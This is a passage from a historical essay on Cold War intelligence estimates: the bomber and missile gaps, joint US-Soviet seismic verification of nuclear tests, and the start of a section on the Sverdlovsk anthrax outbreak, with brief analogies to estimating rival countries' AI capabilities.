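In 1956 the Soviets also tried to lower the American estimate. When General Nathan Twining, the Air Force's chief of staff, visited, they flew only three Bisons and four Bears for him and took his party to an out-of-date engine works and a transport plant. Mihalka thinks they wanted to undo the impression left by the 1955 display. Asked why there were so few bombers, Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, replied that the Soviets were a peaceful people who did not like to boast. The small display was closer to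 the truth than the large one, but the Americans had no more reason to trust it. The Soviets flew ten Bisons at the May 1957 parade, according to the CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957). This was the same number that had alarmed the Air Force at the rehearsals two years earlier.

The tail numbers and photographs alone did not end the bomber gap. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force and the CIA were deadlocked until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts could then abandon the bomber forecast without changing their minds about Soviet intentions, because the Soviets had apparently decided to build missiles instead. The NIE of November 1957 forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if the Soviets rushed. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had taken its old number for bombers and applied it to missiles.

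### Khrushchev's missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an ICBM, and Sputnik soon provided visible evidence of its rockets. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then went well beyond the evidence. He said that his country had all the rockets it needed, and boasted that its factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Mihalka dates Khrushchev's first claims that ICBMs were in production to November 1958.

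On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organized the mass production of ICBMs. He added that this was not a threat and that he only wanted "to make clear the real situation". That November he claimed that the country had stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe any probable opponent off the face of the earth.

*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by two of the agency's analysts, Parkinson and Potter, traces how the claim about mass production got into American analysis. In February or March 1959 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied Soviet missile production, asked the agency's radio-monitoring staff to examine Moscow's statements about rockets. In a June paper assessing the staff's report, he and Proctor accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass production. Inlow had already done so in a January memorandum for the White House,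 after Khrushchev's claims of the previous November but before his February speech.

Proctor's team had used tail numbers to show that the bomber forecast was wrong, but he had no tail numbers for missiles. Inlow's branch had reported that winter that there was little new evidence on ICBM development, and a statement about factories from the head of the Soviet government must have seemed better than nothing. The boast led two capable analysts to stop asking whether mass production had begun and to ask how fast it was going. It did not create the high forecasts, which dated from 1957 and fell somewhat in the year after the speech.

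In August 1959 the CIA consulted a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The previous November, the panel had expected the Soviets to carry out another 20 to 30 ICBM tests by July, but they carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. It still thought the Soviets might have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

### The forecast and the count

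The next estimate, NIE 11-8-59, received final approval in February 1960. For the first time, the analysts counted missiles on launchers, because missiles in storage could not be fired. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on the output of two. The Air Force dissented from the forecasts for the period after mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter compare these figures with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

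| Date | Joint estimate of launchers | Air Force estimate | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961, made little more than a year earlier, was 35 to 50 times too high. For mid-1963, the joint forecast was four to five times too high and the Air Force's was seven times too high. The 1963 forecast was closer only because the Soviets had by then begun deploying a different missile. The small numbers in the table's last column are slightly uncertain. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while the table lists four launchers in the middle of that year. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviet Union.

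### Why the estimates were so high

Analysts made a reasonable mistake, which Parkinson and Potter consider the most important. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, and analysts took this as the strongest available evidence that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the Soviets had decided to deploy very few. The SS-6 was huge, needed an enormous amount of support equipment and used a super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. It was a poor weapon but a good satellite launcher, and it remained the mainstay of the Soviet space programme. The Hyland panel had even considered whether some of the tests were for space flight.

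Analysts also confused what the Soviets could build with what they would build. A calculation from floor space and learning curves gives the most a factory could produce. Americans then compared this maximum with the number of missiles their own government planned to build. In January 1960 the new Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", and that for the first time he had an estimate of what the Soviets would probably do.

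The improved estimate, which is the source of the table above, gave the number of missiles the Soviets were likely to build instead of the most they could build. The numbers were still wrong because the analysts did not know that the Soviets had given up on the SS-6 as a weapon. The change also aroused suspicion. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by promising to find out why officials had changed the "yardstick", and a committee lawyer questioned Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, until late in the afternoon. Officials who raised the estimates in 1957 had not faced such questioning.

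Missing evidence caused as much trouble as misread evidence. By early 1960 nobody had found an operational ICBM site outside the Soviet test range. The Air Force had a list of suspected sites, which it gave to a joint working group only after a formal written request. The group evaluated about 95 locations and confirmed only the test range. It rated four others "possible" and none "probable".

Proctor and Inlow asked American contractors what a missile programme requires, and calculated that a force of the size in the estimates would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They could not explain why there was no sign of such an effort. But the Air Force argued that American intelligence was missing the evidence, because U-2s had not photographed large parts of the country. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber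 force, claimed that the missiles were in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Soviets strengthened this argument by boasting about how easily they could hide launch sites.

If analysts treat a failure to find missiles as a sign that they are hidden, no search can prove that there are none. The Americans had also photographed too little of the Soviet Union for pictures without missiles to be useful evidence. Eisenhower had stopped the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly in the hope of arms control. When the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on 1 May 1960, he was on his way to photograph the two most important suspected missile sites, and the flights ended for good.

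### Who wanted which number

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, which would justify a large American one, both as a reply and because the Soviet missiles would themselves be targets. Companies had interests too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas ICBM, went with Symington to tell Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet ICBM tests. Dulles said there had been six. An investigation found nothing to support Lanphier and suggested that his Air Force sources were counting tests of shorter-range missiles.

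Lanphier had noticed a real contradiction. In Convair's experience, an ICBM needed at least 20 tests before anyone could rely on it, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier and Dulles both reasoned carefully from these two numbers. Lanphier found the forecast easier to believe, so he decided that the test count must be wrong. Dulles found the count easier to believe, and over the following months he and his staff reluctantly decided that the forecast was wrong.

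The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave lower figures. Kaplan reports that they expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, 125 by mid-1962 and 200 by mid-1963. According to Parkinson and Potter, they supported only the low end of the joint range at that stage, and reached 200 for mid-1963 in the August 1960 estimate. On either account, their forecasts were too high but much closer than anyone else's. By June 1961 they were forecasting "a few" launchers for that summer, which was right, and 100 to 200 for mid-1963, when there were 91.

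Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took these figures seriously, because the Army and Navy obviously benefited from them. The Navy's intelligence office had also embarrassed itself by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had the atomic bomb. Its low estimate may have come partly from the same habit of doubting Soviet capabilities and been right by luck. Still, the agencies discounted the Army and Navy for their budget interests while leaving the Air Force, which had more to gain, at the centre of the argument. A source's stake in the answer is a reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show whether the source is wrong.

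Politicians relied on different estimates, often without knowing that others existed. Symington and other Democrats heard mainly the Air Force's figures. So did the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, because the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors after 1958. RAND's analysts tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500, believing that they were being cautious. They did not know that some agencies were predicting 50. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

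Eisenhower was less impressed by the charges of a missile gap that began to spread in 1958, and he asked an aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster reviewed the old estimates and reported that they had assumed a second factory that was never built and production rates that proved wrong. Eisenhower was one of the few people in the debate who judged the new forecast by the record of the previous one. He could not say so publicly without revealing the U-2, and his critics concluded that he was complacent.

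### How the gap closed

The August 1960 estimate was the most divided, with 36 dissenting footnotes. Its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 missiles. Better evidence began to arrive within weeks.

On 18 August 1960 the United States launched the first satellite to return usable photographs of the Soviet Union, under a secret programme called CORONA. According to Bird and Bird, that one mission covered more of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The photographs were less sharp than the U-2's, but for the first time analysts could hope to look everywhere a missile might be. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site at Plesetsk, in the north.

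In October a new Soviet missile exploded at the test range. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. Analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the test range and that testing then stopped for three months. Over the following months, secret sources told them of an explosion that had killed or injured hundreds. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a new missile, later called the SS-7, which used storable fuel. If the Soviets were about to replace the SS-6, they had little reason to deploy many SS-6s.

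Meanwhile a Soviet military intelligence officer, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, had offered his services to the CIA and the British. In the spring of 1961 he told them that the missile gap was a hoax, and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when it was practically nonexistent. He also correctly warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. He was an insider reporting weakness in a state that wanted to look strong, so his claim deserved a good deal of weight. But Penkovsky could have been mistaken or a plant, and Parkinson and Potter say his word alone was not enough to end belief in the gap. It did make Inlow realize how thin the earlier evidence of production and deployment had been.

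The June 1961 estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers that summer at 50 to 100. Satellite photographs from June and July then showed two ICBM complexes, and the Hyland panel met again in September and found no more than 25 operational launch pads. On 21 September the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25. Even the low end was more than twice the later count of four, but the dispute was over. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the missile gap, published the main findings in the *Washington Post*.

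### The boaster, the engineers and the readers

Khrushchev, speaking in public for political effect, claimed less than many people remember, so this was not simply a case of Americans believing Soviet lies. Gallagher and Southard (1960) reviewed his statements since 1957 in a CIA staff study, *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, and found that he had never claimed a decisive advantage over the United States. In June 1959 he told an American visitor that with 30 billion roubles over five or six years he could build enough missiles to destroy every industrial centre in America and Europe, but that he was talking about what the Soviet Union could do, not what it intended. American analysts did not adopt this distinction until 1960, but they had no particular reason to trust his reassurances more than his boasts.

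The Soviet engineers who built the SS-6 must have known how awkward it was to use, and Penkovsky reported that senior officers considered it a failure. But Soviet citizens who talked to foreigners risked harsh treatment by the secret police, and Westerners could not travel in most of the country. The Americans therefore could not infer anything about the missile from the engineers' silence.

Most of the error came from Washington. Khrushchev never gave a number of missiles, and the figure of 500 was based on American assumptions about what the Soviets wanted. In a cheap-talk model, a listener who knows that a speaker always wants to look stronger ignores the boast. Many American readers had reasons not to ignore Khrushchev's boasts, which supported a forecast that helped them. Those who privately doubted the boasts had little to gain by saying so.

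### Did the bluff pay?

Khrushchev's son Sergei once asked his father why he exaggerated. Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles wasn't so important, as long as "Americans believed in our power". This was a sensible aim for the weaker side, because the United States could strike the Soviet Union from bases in several countries, while the Soviets could barely reach America. Convincing Americans that the Soviets had a large missile force might deter an attack even if the force did not exist.

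There is little sign that the bluff won Khrushchev anything more. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Germany and Berlin, and during those months he made his announcement about mass production. NATO held together, and the deadline passed without a settlement. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) compares what Soviet leaders threatened to do in these years with what they could do, and much of the later writing on the bluff draws on it.

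The harm that exaggeration did to the Soviet Union is easier to see. Mihalka compares Khrushchev with the German government of the late 1930s, which at first benefited from inflated reports of its air force, then worried that they were driving Britain to rearm and tried to play them down. Khrushchev did not correct the impression of Soviet missile strength in time. The United States accelerated its missile programmes, and its deployments soon far outstripped the Soviet ones. When the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union was behind, Khrushchev was embarrassed in front of his allies and rivals. Mihalka considers Khrushchev's decision to place missiles in Cuba in 1962 an attempt to repair the imbalance quickly, and it ended in a second humiliation.

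It is unclear how much the boasts added to the American build-up. The Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik were real, and would have frightened Americans even if Khrushchev had said nothing. The Air Force would have asked for more missiles anyway. But if he wanted to slow his rival down, boasting was a very poor way to do it. The bluff could last only until the Americans found a way to check it, and each boast gave them another reason to look for one. The alarm over Soviet missiles helped to persuade Eisenhower to send the U-2s back over the Soviet Union.

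### Missiles and models

Some of this applies directly to AI. An analyst who uses a country's count of advanced chips to work out the largest model it could train has an upper limit, like the Air Force's figure for the Fili plant. What the country actually trains depends on choices that can't be read from the number of chips. Like the Air Force, a company or agency that wants money or light regulation has a reason to prefer a high estimate of its rival. Someone who believes that a rival is hiding a much better model can treat every ordinary published model as proof of secrecy. A good reply is Inlow and Proctor's question of what else we would expect to see if the secret programme existed.

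Other parts of this history do not apply to AI. A missile force needs launch pads, railway lines and construction camps, which can be counted in good enough photographs. A trained AI model is a file, so photographs like those that ended the missile gap would reveal much less about it. But outsiders can test China's open-weight models themselves, as Americans could not do with the SS-6, so exaggerating about those models is much riskier than boasting was for Khrushchev.

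The speed of correction also matters. The missile gap estimates took about four years to correct, and missile forces changed slowly enough that the correction was still useful. If two countries' AI models are months apart, a correction that takes four years would come too late.

It is also harder to predict whether a Chinese AI developer would overstate or understate its capabilities. The Soviets mostly wanted to look strong, apart from Twining's visit in 1956, whereas a Chinese developer may also gain from looking weak.

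The Americans used spies and satellites to learn how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had, and kept most of the evidence secret. It convinced Eisenhower, but Congress and the public could only take his word for it, and many did not. American and Soviet scientists never tried to count missiles together, although by 1958 they were discussing how to detect each other's nuclear tests.

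## Measuring each other's nuclear tests, 1958 to 1988

In the late 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were considering a ban on nuclear tests, largely because radioactive fallout had frightened people around the world. No government wanted to stop testing while a rival continued in secret, so a ban was worth signing only if instruments could detect hidden explosions. Moscow had reason to prefer the finding that detection was easy, because a treaty would then need few foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Some influential American weapons scientists wanted no treaty, so they had reason to prefer the finding that detection was hard, which would block a treaty unless the Soviets admitted many inspectors.

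Scientists from the two sides tried to answer this question together, and kept at it, with long interruptions, for thirty years.

### The Conference of Experts

The first meeting, the Conference of Experts, opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study whether anyone could detect a breach of an agreement to suspend nuclear tests (United Nations, *Report of the Conference of Experts*, 1958). President Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries" to political decisions. According to Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty, 1996), the Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the experts would first find out whether a treaty could work.

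The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. James Fisk led the Americans, who had about a dozen physicists and seismologists as advisers and three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate delegations. Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet one, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The CIA's Herbert Scoville wrote in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the other three eastern delegations only read papers that the Soviets had apparently prepared.

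Scoville found that the Soviets generally relied on simplified theory and made detection look easy, while the Western experts relied on measurements and stressed the difficulties. Nikolai Semenov, a Soviet Nobel laureate, amused the Western scientists by saying that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviets did change their position when shown data. They had calculated that microphones could detect explosions in the air at long distances. Three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and found that the distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western figures with minor changes.

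They resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris for several weeks, apparently because they feared spying. They eventually agreed that a country's own aircraft would fly the missions over its territory, with foreign observers on board.

Underground tests were the hardest problem. From a distance, only seismic waves could reveal a deep explosion, and earthquakes produce them too. The experts agreed to tell the two apart by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so its first wave should push the ground up at every station, whereas an earthquake's should pull it down at some. They agreed that at least five stations had to record this first movement clearly. The waves from a small explosion fade quickly, so detecting smaller tests required more stations.

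Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton, the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110, with help from existing earthquake stations. The Western experts objected that a host country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in a station, so that an upward movement was recorded as a downward one.

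Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise, and the conference adopted a version of it on 21 August. The network would have 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, and would identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as an explosion of five kilotons or more. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be in the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more staff. Inspectors might need to visit the sites of events that remained unexplained. The Soviets expected about 20 such events a year and the Americans about 100.

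Scoville came away convinced that the Soviets did not plan to cheat, because they had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton tests and a cheat would have wanted a less sensitive one. This is weaker evidence than he thought, because the 100 stations they offered could not have detected tests that small. Their concessions on foreign observers and inspections are better evidence, though these would have committed them to little until there was a treaty. The conference also did not settle who would decide on an inspection. The West wanted one for every suspicious event, and the Soviets wanted a veto.

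The experts had based all their conclusions about underground tests on one nuclear explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada in September 1957. Even the distance at which it had been detected was in dispute. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the same Alaskan instrument picked up many signals of similar size that day, so the new figure was doubtful too.

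### How the agreement broke down

On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, told Tsarapkin about new data from Hardtack II, a series of underground explosions the United States had set off in Nevada the previous October. The data suggested that Rainier's seismic magnitude was lower than the experts had believed, which meant that more earthquakes would look like a small nuclear test, perhaps ten to fifteen times as many. The agreed network would therefore work reliably only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide could pass for five-kiloton explosions.

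Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, proposed that a country could cheat by muffling a test in a large underground cavity, a method that became known as decoupling. A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged, and the waves would be as much as 300 times weaker.

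A joint working group met late in 1959 to examine the new data. Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the cavity theory, and Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". The Soviets eventually admitted that it was sound in principle, but the group agreed on little else. It issued a report of its proceedings rather than a joint finding, with one annex of agreed recommendations and three giving separate Soviet, British and American views. Each side accused the other of bending science to policy, and Eisenhower publicly blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts.

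### Whose complaints were fair

The Soviets first refused to consider the Hardtack data because the seismometers were not the type specified in 1958. This was a poor excuse, since the Americans had compared the two types on small chemical explosions and found that the Hardtack instruments worked better. But other Soviet objections had merit. Only two of the eight explosions produced enough data to be useful, and fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded them were calibrated to measure magnitude. The Americans also included stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens the waves. This lowered the explosions' measured magnitude and so raised the number of earthquakes that seemed to match them.

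Romney had forecast 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the real number was about zero. He had overestimated how many earthquakes there are, underestimated what a good network could detect, and assumed that explosions produce weaker signals than they do. All three errors made a test ban look harder to police. They may reflect bias, or the caution of someone who had only two usable explosions to work from.

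American research also corrected some of the American errors. The quarrel led the United States to spend far more on seismology, and by 1962 the new programme, Project VELA, had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40.

The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty would work out how to evade one. This was unfair, because nobody can design an inspection system without thinking about how to cheat it. The Americans were right that a cavity would muffle an explosion, but it did so by less than Latter had suggested. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a history of the later joint seismic project, reports that the signal was reduced by a factor of about 60 in an American test in 1966 and about 30 in a Soviet one in 1976. An earlier nuclear explosion had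 made the Soviet cavity, and a cheat could hardly have set that off unnoticed.

Edward Teller, the physicist who led the opposition to a ban, overstated his case too. He said that the American panel that studied detection before the Geneva conference had ignored deliberate evasion. But *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists an appendix by Bethe and Harold Brown on concealing underground tests.

A Soviet claim that the Americans rejected in 1960 turned out to be about right. In March the Soviets fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. Latter said he did not accept this because the Soviets "have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales would now expect the two explosions to have had about the same magnitude. The claim was an early hint that seismic waves travel better under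 parts of the Soviet Union than under Nevada. If the Americans had been able to check it, they might have avoided much of the later dispute about Soviet yields.

In the same month, the Soviets offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Americans had suggested this limit and thought it was equivalent to about 20 kilotons, but it was closer to 10 kilotons in Nevada and about 2.5 kilotons at the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviets later used. Neither side knew that the limit would have been about four times as strict for the Soviets as for the Americans.

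In February 1959, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Deadlock at Geneva*, the Soviets said they would have no confidence in internationally staffed posts, even in India, Sweden or Mexico. In 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismometers, known as "black boxes", at an unofficial Pugwash conference in London, and the Soviet government took up the idea. But Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year, and Khrushchev would accept two or three. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth traces the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground tests legal, to the disagreement of 1959.

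### Reading a yield from a distance

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was due to take effect in 1976, and both governments said they were observing the limit, although the United States had not ratified the treaty. Seismologists now had to estimate the size of an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, as well as detect it.

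They could measure the magnitude of the waves well enough by averaging the readings from many stations. To convert it into a yield, they needed explosions of known size, and the Americans had published yields only from Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for large explosions there, where Y is the yield in kilotons and m is the magnitude of the waves that travel through the body of the Earth:

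log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs seismic waves, while the older, more stable rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of them through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan, and a formula based on Nevada tests overestimates its yield. To correct for this, seismologists subtract the difference between the sites, known as the bias, from the magnitude before using the formula. Evernden and Marsh put the bias at about 0.45.

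If they are right, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.15, compared with 5.70 in Nevada. Without a correction, the formula gives a yield of about 550 kilotons for that test. The table shows how much the estimated yield depends on the correction, for that legal test and for one of magnitude 6.2, about the largest the Soviets recorded after 1976.

| Correction subtracted | Apparent yield of a legal 150-kiloton test | Apparent yield at magnitude 6.2 |
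|---|---|---|
| None | 550 | 630 |
| 0.20 | 310 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 200 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 150 | 173 |

Defense Department studies found a bias in the early 1970s, but the US government did not accept that there was one until 1977. It then chose a correction of 0.2, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. With that correction, a Soviet test at the legal limit looked twice as large as the treaty allowed. The Reagan administration's charges of Soviet cheating relied on this correction.

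Evernden and Marsh checked the larger correction in several ways. Explosions also send waves along the Earth's surface, which the deep rock affects much less. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did, and a correction of 0.35 to 0.45 removed the difference. The CIA had also estimated, from other evidence, that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. The larger correction gave yields for five large tests from before 1976 that matched the CIA's estimates, while the government's correction gave 600 to 800 kilotons, a size for which the Soviets had no known warhead.

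They also argued that, with the larger correction, the range of bomb sizes the Soviets tested looked much like the American range. This argument is less convincing because it assumes that the Soviets designed and tested bombs as the Americans did, the same kind of assumption the Air Force had made about Soviet bombers. The evidence from surface waves does not depend on this assumption.

It is harder to say whether every Soviet test was legal. Even with a correction of 0.45, the largest tests after 1978 had estimated yields of 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the excess probably came from details of the rock or the formula, and saw no advantage to the Soviets in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. A later formula for the Soviet site, which Richards and Zavales quote, gives about 215 kilotons at magnitude 6.2. At this size, a difference of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated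 yield by about a third, and seismologists average their readings in different ways. The evidence in 1987 refuted the charge of large violations but could not rule out small ones.

American experts were divided, and Amramina and Pilipenko argue that this let the administration choose the opinion it liked. Most of the experts who believed the violations had occurred worked for the government, but not all government experts agreed. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of cheating.

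Soviet secrecy made the alleged violations harder to disprove. Moscow could have published the yields of a few old tests, or readings taken near its test sites. Instead, its censors cut articles about the allegations out of Western journals before the journals reached Soviet libraries, including articles showing that no violations had occurred.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a pause in Soviet nuclear testing and tried to persuade Reagan to do the same. That October the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that foreigners could place seismometers around the Semipalatinsk test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already calling for stations at both countries'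 sites. Each government had said that the other made a test ban impossible to verify, and in the Los Angeles Times' *Gear Put in Desert to Supply Data to Soviets*, Cochran described the project as a way "to call the bluff of both parties".

The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement in Moscow on 28 May 1986. According to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*, a team from three American universities set up the first station six weeks later, on 9 July. The three stations formed a triangle around the test site, 200 to 300 kilometres from its centre. The Soviets did not allow the Americans on the site, but gave them geological and seismic data and let them choose where to put the stations.

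The Soviet seismologists had more trouble. When they came to the United States in November to choose sites for matching stations, the State Department would not let them into Nevada, so they had to choose from a distance. The US government had itself complained for years that the Soviets refused on-site inspections. The Nevada stations did not begin operating until early 1988.

In 1986 the Institute of Physics of the Earth in Moscow, which ran the Soviet side, wrote that American instruments were well ahead in technology and readiness. The admission was unflattering, but it was also a good argument for funding better Soviet instruments. The institute built a digital recorder with a Soviet computer, and its staff installed it beside the American equipment at Deep Springs in California.

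To calibrate the stations, the scientists set off three chemical explosions of 10 or 20 tons in each country. They found that waves from a Soviet test should be more than twice as strong as waves from an equal test in Nevada, measured at the same distance. Doubling a wave's strength adds 0.3 to its magnitude, which is a logarithmic scale, so the bias had to be larger than the official 0.2. They also concluded that three stations at this distance could detect explosions as small as 0.01 kilotons, one hundredth of the size the experts of 1958 had struggled with.

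The stations could not show how large earlier Soviet tests had been, because none of those tests had a yield that both sides had measured. Getting such a measurement would take a nuclear explosion with instruments right next to it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields close to the bomb, with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers run a cable down a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave from the explosion crushes it from the bottom up. The rate at which the cable shortens gives the shock wave's speed, which increases with the yield, as the physicist Frederick Lamb explains. The method requires no correction for the deep rock, but foreigners must work within a few hundred metres of another country's bomb. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, it also works poorly below 75 kilotons. Many seismologists suspected that the administration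 was promoting CORRTEX to delay a complete test ban.

In the summer of 1988 the two governments jointly measured one explosion at each test site. Soviet scientists and engineers worked at the Nevada Test Site before the first explosion, in August, and Americans worked at Semipalatinsk before the second, on 14 September (Ringdal and Fyen, 1988). Each side put its own instruments at the other's site, and seismologists recorded both explosions from a distance. This gave them a Soviet test whose magnitude and yield both sides knew. One explosion could not determine the slope of the line relating magnitude to yield at Semipalatinsk, but the dispute had been mainly about the line's height.

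According to Amramina and Pilipenko, Soviet and American specialists used the results to recalculate earlier yields and concluded that the Soviets had never broken the 150-kiloton limit at Semipalatinsk. One calibrated explosion cannot prove this for tests close to the limit, and Pilipenko works at the institute that ran the Soviet half of the seismic project. But the experiment supported what independent American seismologists had been saying for years.

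In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol to the 1974 treaty. It allowed on-site inspections and measurements at the other side's tests, and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. The United States then ratified the treaty, 16 years after signing it.

It is hard to know how much of this the scientists achieved. Participants wrote many of the accounts, including *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), and US-Soviet relations were improving for other reasons. Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed seismologists who took part in the joint work, and most said they had already known the main results. By their account, the joint measurements made it harder for politicians to keep claiming that the question was open.

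### Why the host's data became believable

The Soviets benefited from a large correction, so American officials had reason to doubt Soviet figures that supported one. A host could also have cheated on the calibration. If the Soviets had set off 150 kilotons and announced 100, seismologists would have concluded that Soviet rock made bombs look bigger than they were, and would later have read a test of 225 kilotons as 150. The Soviets could not easily have done this in 1988, because the Americans had their own cable next to the bomb. With the chemical explosions, the visitors could see how much explosive went into the ground.

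Each country also hosted the other's scientists and sent its own. If one side claimed that its rival's instruments were useless or that access was too limited, the rival could say the same about the next explosion. This reciprocity discouraged obstruction but did not rule it out, as the State Department showed in 1986.

Some Soviet data had been believable all along. For decades, Soviet seismological bulletins had published the times at which waves from distant earthquakes reached a station at Semipalatinsk. Waves that pass quickly through the deep rock also lose less strength, so Evernden could work out the bias from these times, and got 0.45. The Soviets had published the times as routine earthquake records before the argument over the bias began, and stations in other countries had recorded many of the same earthquakes. To mislead anyone about the bias, the Soviets would have had to falsify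 the times for years while keeping them consistent with the foreign records.

Scientists can also measure an explosion's yield, a physical quantity, separately from its shock waves, body waves and surface waves. There is no close equivalent for measuring an AI model's ability. Outsiders got another check when official Soviet yields were published. Richards said in *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights* (2008) that comparing these yields with estimates made from a distance suggested that seismologists could by then monitor tests very well.

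Estimates of a test's yield remain highly uncertain when the testing country does not cooperate. According to UC Santa Cruz, published estimates of North Korea's 2017 test ranged from 30 to 300 kilotons.

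## Soviet scientists' false account of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, 1979 to 1994

Seven weeks after American seismologists set up their first station in Kazakhstan in 1986, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson flew to Moscow to ask Soviet physicians about the 1979 anthrax epidemic in Sverdlovsk. They seemed as open as the seismologists' hosts, answering his questions for two and a half days, giving him documents and agreeing to lecture in the United States. But they told him the epidemic had come from contaminated meat, when it had come from a military laboratory. Washington most wanted to know how far the Soviet Union had gone in its work on anthrax, and their account hid this.

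### The epidemic and the accusation

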